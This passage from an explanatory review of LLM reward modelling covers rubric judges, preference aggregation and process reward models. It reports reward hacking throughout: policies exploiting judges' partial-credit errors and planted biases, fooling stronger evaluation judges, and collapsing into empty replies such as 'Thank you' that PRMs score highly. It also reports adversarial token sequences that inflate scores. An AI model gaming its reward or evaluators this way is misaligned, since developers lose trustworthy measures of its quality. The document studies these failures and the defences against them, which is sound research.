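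The share of new credits that are mistakes can rise even if the policy isn't exploiting the judge more, because genuine improvements may slow down while the judge keeps making the same number of mistakes. The other results are stronger evidence of increased exploitation. The weak judge's rewards kept rising after the panel's had levelled off, and the model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain. With the strong judge, the score was still rising at the end.

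The weak judge often accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. For example, it might give credit for a diagnosis alone when the criterion also required a reason for it. It also gave credit for claims that the answer only implied, and for text on the right topic that didn't make the required point. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but about a seventh as many.

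A better judge can't make up for an incomplete rubric. After training with the strong judge on medical questions, the frontier models chose the trained model over the original on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but chose the original on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics made it too easy to gain reward by adding material. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% depended on avoiding errors or other faults. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it might go wrong. The researchers note that this evidence is correlational, and all the judges were language models, so doctors might have disagreed with them. If the explanation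 is right, the reward was misspecified, and a scalar reward could give errors more weight.

Adding negative criteria may not be enough. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfall criteria from their rubrics, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect a language model struggles to predict which mistakes another model will make. HealthBench may also be a poor test of negative criteria, since about three-quarters of its rubric weight rewards including something.

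Some weaknesses in a judge are harder to exploit than others. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces an environment in which researchers plant a known bias in the judge and test whether the policy learns to exploit it. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), policies exploited six of eight planted biases, after between 68 and 478 training steps. The review also describes an experiment in which policies trained with reasoning judges learned to fool the stronger judge used to evaluate them, so a high mark from a second judge does not prove quality.

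Developers can look for signs of trouble without a second judge. Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the policy's prompt and measured how much this changed its predictions. The difference shrank as the policy learned to meet the criteria without being shown them. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking around the time the panel's scores peaked, so a developer could use this measure to decide when to stop training.

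### When people want different things

A reward may also combine the aims of different people. Suppose three equally large groups rank explanations A, B and C from best to worst. The first group's order is A, B, C, the second's is B, C, A, and the third's is C, A, B. Each group's ranking is consistent, but two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Bradley–Terry scores can't represent this cycle. The best fit gives all three explanations the same score, which predicts an even split in every comparison.

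Even without a cycle, one score can hide a disagreement. Suppose 60% of people always prefer a short explanation and 40% always prefer a detailed one. The Bradley–Terry model scores the short explanation higher by log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. It would learn the same gap if everyone were unsure and chose the short one 60% of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise comparisons alone can't identify such groups, and that rankings of three or more completions are needed.

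The gap doesn't show how much people care, either. If the detailed explanation slightly annoys the majority but is essential to the minority, the short one still wins 60% of comparisons. A policy that maximises the score will always write the short explanation, so the minority will never get the detailed one.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes Nash Learning from Human Feedback, which drops the single score. It treats training as a game between two policies, each trained to write the completion that people are more likely to prefer. In the cycle, a policy that always writes A loses two-thirds of its comparisons with one that always writes C. A policy that writes each explanation a third of the time wins half its comparisons against any opponent, so it is the solution of the game.

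To run this game, the developer needs a preference model that allows cycles. The General Preference Model, which *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds on, scores pairs of completions directly. Swapping the two completions reverses the sign of the score, but the scores for different pairs need not fit a single ranking.

Nash learning handles cycles, but it doesn't protect a minority. In the 60/40 example, the short explanation wins 60% of its comparisons with the detailed one, so the solution is always to write the short one. The results of four rules can be worked out exactly:

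| Rule | Short explanations | Majority satisfied | Minority satisfied | Everyone satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest Bradley–Terry score | 100% | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Nash learning | 100% | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Bradley–Terry score with a drift penalty, β = 1 | 60% | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| Best result for the worse-off group | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The third row assumes the starting model writes both explanations equally often. With β at 0.1 instead of 1, the policy would write the short one about 98% of the time. To apply the last rule, the developer needs to know which group each person belongs to. She could then track each group's average satisfaction and use a multiplier to give more weight to the group with the lower average.

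All four rules assume that the model can't tell who is asking. If the prompt shows that the reader is a beginner, or the model asks how much detail the reader wants, a single reward can favour the explanation that suits that person. This could satisfy everyone, which no fixed mixture of short and detailed explanations can do.

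## Whether step scores hold up when a model is trained on them

Training on several scores tends to raise whichever is easiest to raise, no matter how the developer combines them. This is a particular risk with a process reward model (PRM), because the policy can learn to produce steps that the PRM overrates. Much of the evidence for PRMs comes from using them to choose among finished solutions, where the policy never learns from the scores.

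### Why DeepSeek set step scores aside

*DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for dropping PRMs. First, general reasoning has no obvious unit. A line of algebra is clearly a step, but it is harder to divide up a passage in which a model doubts its method, tries a small case and goes back. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, because labels from models may be too inaccurate and people can't label enough steps by hand. Third, the policy learns to exploit the PRM, and retraining the PRM to keep up takes more computation and complicates the process.

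DeepSeek calls this exploitation inevitable but gives no figures for its PRM. Its published example of reward hacking comes from its helpfulness reward model, whose scores kept rising while the policy got worse at programming contests. DeepSeek cautions that its failures don't prove that PRMs can't work, and says PRMs are good at ranking finished solutions and guiding searches. In its experiments, though, the benefits during large-scale training were too small to justify the extra computation.

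### Why choosing is easier than training

Suppose one completion in a thousand contains a pattern that a PRM overrates. If the PRM picks the best of eight completions, the pattern has only a 0.8% chance of appearing, so the flaw hardly matters. But a training run as large as DeepSeek's would sample about 5,300 such completions even if the policy never changed, and each update on one of them would make the pattern more common.

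Selection tests can also hide how poorly a PRM judges steps. Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba tested eleven PRMs on solutions with the right answer but at least one wrong step. Nine of the PRMs located the error in fewer than 40% of these solutions, and the worst did so in 3.8%. Four PRMs gave their lowest score to the last step in more than 40% of the solutions they rated. The last step usually contains the answer, and the lowest score largely determines which solution is selected, so these PRMs behaved much like outcome reward models.

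### High scores and almost no right answers

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter PRM, the one that scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, and two PRMs from the Skywork series. They began by altering existing solutions or the questions that went with them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average scores changed as follows:

| Alteration | Alibaba PRM | Skywork PRM (7 billion parameters) |
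|---|---|---|
| Rewording the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Changing the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Adding an unsupported assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Substituting an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |

Changes of style rightly had little effect on either PRM's scores, but many changes that broke the logic lowered the scores too little. A solution to an unrelated question should score close to zero, yet the two PRMs lowered its score by only 0.32 and 0.20 on average. These averages may make the PRMs look worse than they are, because ProcessBench includes flawed solutions whose scores were probably low before the change.

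The researchers then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on AIME 2024 problems with GRPO, using PRM scores as the only reward. With the smaller Skywork PRM, which also has 1.5 billion parameters, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With Alibaba's PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero.

The policy trained on scores from Skywork's PRM wrote elaborate solutions with flawed reasoning. The policy trained on scores from Alibaba's PRM answered every problem with only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step". Tiwari and colleagues had used the lowest step score as the reward for Alibaba's PRM, and this response had no mathematical errors to lower that score because it contained no mathematics.

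To measure how much of the Skywork reward came from style, they reworded the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after training, and 0.472 after the rewording. The share of the gain that disappeared was

(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 43%

The other 57% isn't evidence of better reasoning, since the policy still solved almost nothing. It may partly reflect habits that rewording doesn't remove, such as writing longer or more complicated arguments.

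In the first test, rewording had lowered the Skywork PRM's scores by only 0.02 on average, compared with 0.17 here. The drop may be larger here because the model learned during training to use phrases that the PRM overrates and that ordinary solutions rarely contain. The comparison isn't exact, because the first test used the larger Skywork PRM.

The results of another experiment also didn't predict what would happen in training. Tiwari and colleagues searched for sequences of 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. On solutions not used in the search, the best sequence raised the small Skywork PRM's average score from 0.31 to 0.92, but it barely affected the larger Skywork PRM and slightly lowered the score from Alibaba's PRM. Yet Alibaba's PRM was the quicker of the two to fail in training. The attack added tokens but kept the wrong steps, while a policy in training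 could stop writing steps altogether.

The policy was small and the problems were very hard for it. An accuracy of 3–4% is about one of AIME's 30 problems, so accuracy could not fall much further. The experiment shows that a PRM's reward can reach its maximum without any improvement in reasoning, but not what would happen to a policy that can already solve many of its training problems.

On the easier problems of GSM8K, *VeriGate* found that training on step scores alone worked much worse than training on answer checks for a small policy, but almost as well for a larger one. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy reached 31.2% when rewarded with the product of the Alibaba PRM's step scores, compared with 71.1% when the reward came from checking answers. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, the figures were 92.0% and 92.3%.

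### How a sum pays for extra steps

Part of the trouble can come from adding up the step scores, as reinforcement learning usually does. Suppose a correct three-step solution to the multiples-of-3 problem earns 0.9 per step, or 2.7 in total. If the policy adds five sentences that restate the problem, and each earns 0.8, the total rises to 6.7 although the solution is no better.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replace the sum of the step scores with their minimum. The short solution then gets 0.9 and the padded one gets 0.8. Adding another score can never raise the minimum, so padding a solution can no longer increase its reward.

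The change also affects which steps get the credit. With a sum, each step's credit is its own score plus all later scores. In the method of Cheng and colleagues, every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst score, and later steps get zero. Their PRM gives negative scores to wrong steps, so a flawed solution might look like this:

| Step | Score | Credit with a sum | Credit with a minimum |
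|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan: multiply the count by the average | +0.8 | +0.8 | −0.6 |
| 2. The average is 51 | +0.9 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 3. There are 34 multiples | −0.6 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| 4. 34 × 51 = 1,734 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

Before a baseline is subtracted, training on the sum of the step scores makes the plan more probable and the attempt to carry it out less probable. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern in a real training example, and policies trained on the sum learned to discuss a problem without solving it. Training on the minimum makes every step leading to the false count less probable. This penalises the average even though it is correct, but an answer check would also penalise every step of this solution.

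The experiments used a process reward model (PRM) trained on PRM800K, OpenAI's human-labelled dataset, to train a 7-billion-parameter language model for mathematics. When the step scores were summed, training collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. When the minimum score was used instead, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps, and the best saved version reached 49.3%. Training with an answer check alone reached 48.3%, but took about three times as many steps to match the PRM-trained model's accuracy on MATH-500.

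Adding answer checks for a tenth of the problems raised the result to 53.3%, five points higher than with the answer check alone. Most of that lead comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy was 82.5% instead of 60.0%. On the other four, the average lead was only about 0.6 points. Two other base models also did best with the mixture, by 2.7 and 3.8 points, so the benefit is probably real but smaller than five points.

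Taking the minimum of the step scores delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. In the main run with PRM scores alone, accuracy fell sharply at step 270 while the reward kept rising, and the same problem appeared in every experiment of this kind. The policy had started writing "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. A minimum removes the reward for adding steps, but it can still reward writing fewer, because every new step is another chance to score badly. The PRM also rates each step without seeing whether anything follows, so it gave these replies high scores. Tiwari and colleagues' policy exploited the same weakness with its one-sentence answers.

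In another experiment, a poorly chosen baseline penalised solutions with more steps, and the policy learned to put everything into a single step. This supports DeepSeek's first objection, because a policy that controls where steps begin and end can change what the PRM is grading.

### Why reasoning models confuse PRMs

A PRM can give unreliable scores even when no policy is being trained on them. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) used PRMs to guide seven language models as they solved problems. The PRMs helped ordinary math models but not reasoning models, which they sometimes made worse.

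To find out why, Dontsov and colleagues examined Alibaba's PRM with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that are easier to interpret. They found that 80% of the reasoning features they analysed responded to formatting, such as spacing, punctuation and unusual characters, rather than mathematical content. Reasoning models also comment on their own thinking in ways not found in standard solutions, and the researchers conclude that this makes the PRM's scores unreliable.

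A feature can be active without affecting the score much, so the 80% figure doesn't mean that formatting determines 80% of a score. The explanation is still plausible, because the solutions in Alibaba's training data came from ordinary mathematical models and so probably contained few examples of self-correction.

Dontsov and colleagues studied PRMs as guides, not as training rewards. But if a policy began to produce expressions of doubt and self-correction during training, its output would become more like the text on which the PRM did badly. Updating the PRM along with the policy might prevent this, though DeepSeek objected to that extra work.

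### Using the PRM only when every answer is wrong

*VeriGate* uses PRM scores only when every answer in a group is wrong, because GRPO then gives the policy nothing to learn from. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, the policy learns from the answer check alone, exactly as in GRPO. All-wrong groups are common. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 45.6% of the prompts in the MATH dataset produced no right answer before training, and 39.9% still produced none after one pass through the data.

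In an all-wrong group, each step's credit is the sum of its own score and all later scores. The software subtracts the average credit of all steps in the group and divides by the standard deviation. With Alibaba's PRM as the grader, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy had these average accuracies on six benchmarks:

| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer check only | 24.8% |
| Product of PRM scores only | 10.0% |
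| Answer check, with the product of PRM scores when all answers are wrong | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step credits, used for every group | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

The rule about when to use the PRM matters more than the method of assigning credit to steps. Adding that rule to the crude product raised accuracy by 16.7 points, and VeriGate's step credits added another 1.1. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, VeriGate reached 43.6%, compared with 42.0% for the answer check alone.

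The paper reports gains of about 20% and 12%. These are averages of the relative improvement on each benchmark, so they give a lot of weight to tests with low scores. For the larger policy, AIME accuracy rose from 6.67% to 10%, a 50% relative improvement but only one more problem solved out of 30.

A policy trained to score well on one PRM can still score poorly on another. On the hardest problems, the policy trained only on products of the Alibaba PRM's scores earned 0.51 from that PRM but 0.03 from Math-Shepherd, a PRM not used in its training. VeriGate's policy earned 0.20 from the Alibaba PRM and 0.14 from Math-Shepherd. But both policies solved fewer than 2% of these problems, so VeriGate's higher Math-Shepherd score did not bring more right answers.

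VeriGate also keeps some of the incentive to write more steps. Suppose two wrong solutions have four and ten steps, and every step scores 0.5. The first step's credit is 2 in the short solution and 5 in the long one. The average credit over all 14 steps is about 2.3, so every step of the short solution is below average, while the first six steps of the long one are above it. The paper's proof that shifting or rescaling all the credits in a group leaves training unchanged doesn't cover this case, because adding the same amount to every step score raises the credit of early steps more than that of late ones. Restricting the PRM to all-wrong groups limits how often this can happen.

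### Scores that multiply to the chance of success

A different defence is to train the PRM so that its step scores must agree with the final result. In Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM), the method of Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, the reward model estimates for each step the probability h that the solution first goes wrong there, given that everything before it was sound. The step's reward is

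r = log(1 − h)

If three steps have error probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, their rewards are about −0.11, −0.22 and −0.69. These add up to −1.02, the logarithm of the estimated chance that the solution is right (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36). No step's reward can be above zero, so the policy can't increase its total reward by padding the solution with extra steps.

CRM scores a solution by multiplying step probabilities, as Lightman and colleagues did, but it learns those probabilities differently. Training raises the product when the answer is right, and when the answer is wrong it lowers the product and raises the error probability at the first wrong step. The step rewards therefore add up to an estimate of the outcome, and the policy maximises that total.

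An empty completion has a total of zero, the highest possible, so the formula alone would not stop a policy from writing almost nothing. CRM depends on the trained model assigning such completions a low probability of success. In the experiments, the policy did not collapse into near-empty completions, but with an ordinary PRM, completions became long and repetitive while the reward rose and accuracy fell.

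After training a 7-billion-parameter mathematical model with each reward, the researchers measured its accuracy on six benchmarks. The averages were:

| Reward | Without an answer check | With an answer check |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check alone | – | 43.7% |
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9% | – |
| Minimum of step scores | 42.2% | 46.7% |
| CRM | 48.5% | 49.7% |

Training with CRM alone did better than training with the exact answer check, which is the strongest result here for training on a PRM. Nearly half of its 4.9-point lead comes from AIME 2024, where the model trained with CRM solved 13 of the 30 problems and the model trained with the answer check solved 9. Without that test, the lead is 3.2 points. CRM also needs known answers at an earlier stage, because its reward model was trained on labels that came from checking whether sampled continuations reached the correct answer.

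### Step rewards without a learned grader

If a program can check the steps, the policy has no PRM to exploit. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a model with only 0.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, whose reference solutions list each calculation. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched those calculations, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. The researchers compared this reward with an answer check and three mixtures of the two. They also had the reasoning assessed on 45 of the questions for some of the models:

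| Weight on steps | Weight on the answer | Accuracy | Solutions with valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% | 10% | 61.1% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 57.4% | – |
| 10% | 90% | 49.3% | – |
| 0% | 100% | 53.8% | 40% |

Training with step rewards gave accuracy about ten points higher than training with the answer check. One likely reason is partial credit, since five failed attempts at a problem can still earn different rewards if they differ in how many steps match. The last matching calculation also usually gives the answer, so step rewards include some of the same information as an answer check.

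The effect on reasoning was less favourable. According to the abstract, the model trained only on step scores produced more valid reasoning, but in the detailed results it had the lowest share of valid solutions. Its solutions also strayed furthest from the reference length, by an average of 6.5 steps, compared with 3.6 for the model trained on the answer check. With a weight of just 10% on the answer, reasoning was far better and accuracy only slightly lower.

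Palandye and colleagues ran each version once, so the differences could partly be due to chance, including the odd result that a 10% weight on steps did worse than none. Their reward also gives no credit for a valid method that uses different calculations from the reference. This is a minor limitation on school word problems, but it would be a serious one on problems with many possible solutions.

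### Where step scores earn their place

PRMs are still useful for choosing among solutions from ordinary math models, though the gains can be small. On seven benchmarks, Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter PRM picked a right answer from eight attempts 67.6% of the time on average, compared with 66.2% for a majority vote. Its 72-billion-parameter PRM reached 69.3%, while an outcome reward model of the same size reached 68.9%.

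Guided search makes more use of step scores. In beam search, the software samples several next steps, keeps the highest-scoring partial solutions and extends them. Zhang, Shan and colleagues used this method with a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH-500. With 100 samples per problem, CRM reached 64.1%, an outcome reward model 60.7% and an ordinary PRM 60.1%. Beam search needs scores that can be compared across partial solutions, and CRM's probabilities are meant to allow this.

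In training, the best-supported use of a PRM is to supplement an answer check, either on problems the policy never solves or on problems without a reference answer. CRM's results suggest that a PRM may sometimes work alone. But the largest policy in any of these training experiments had 7 billion parameters, and DeepSeek, working at a much larger scale, found the benefits too small.

Tiwari and colleagues recommend that developers do a trial training run and measure accuracy separately from the reward before relying on a PRM. The trial would have to be long, because Cheng and colleagues' policy improved for more than 200 steps before it learned to write "Thank you".
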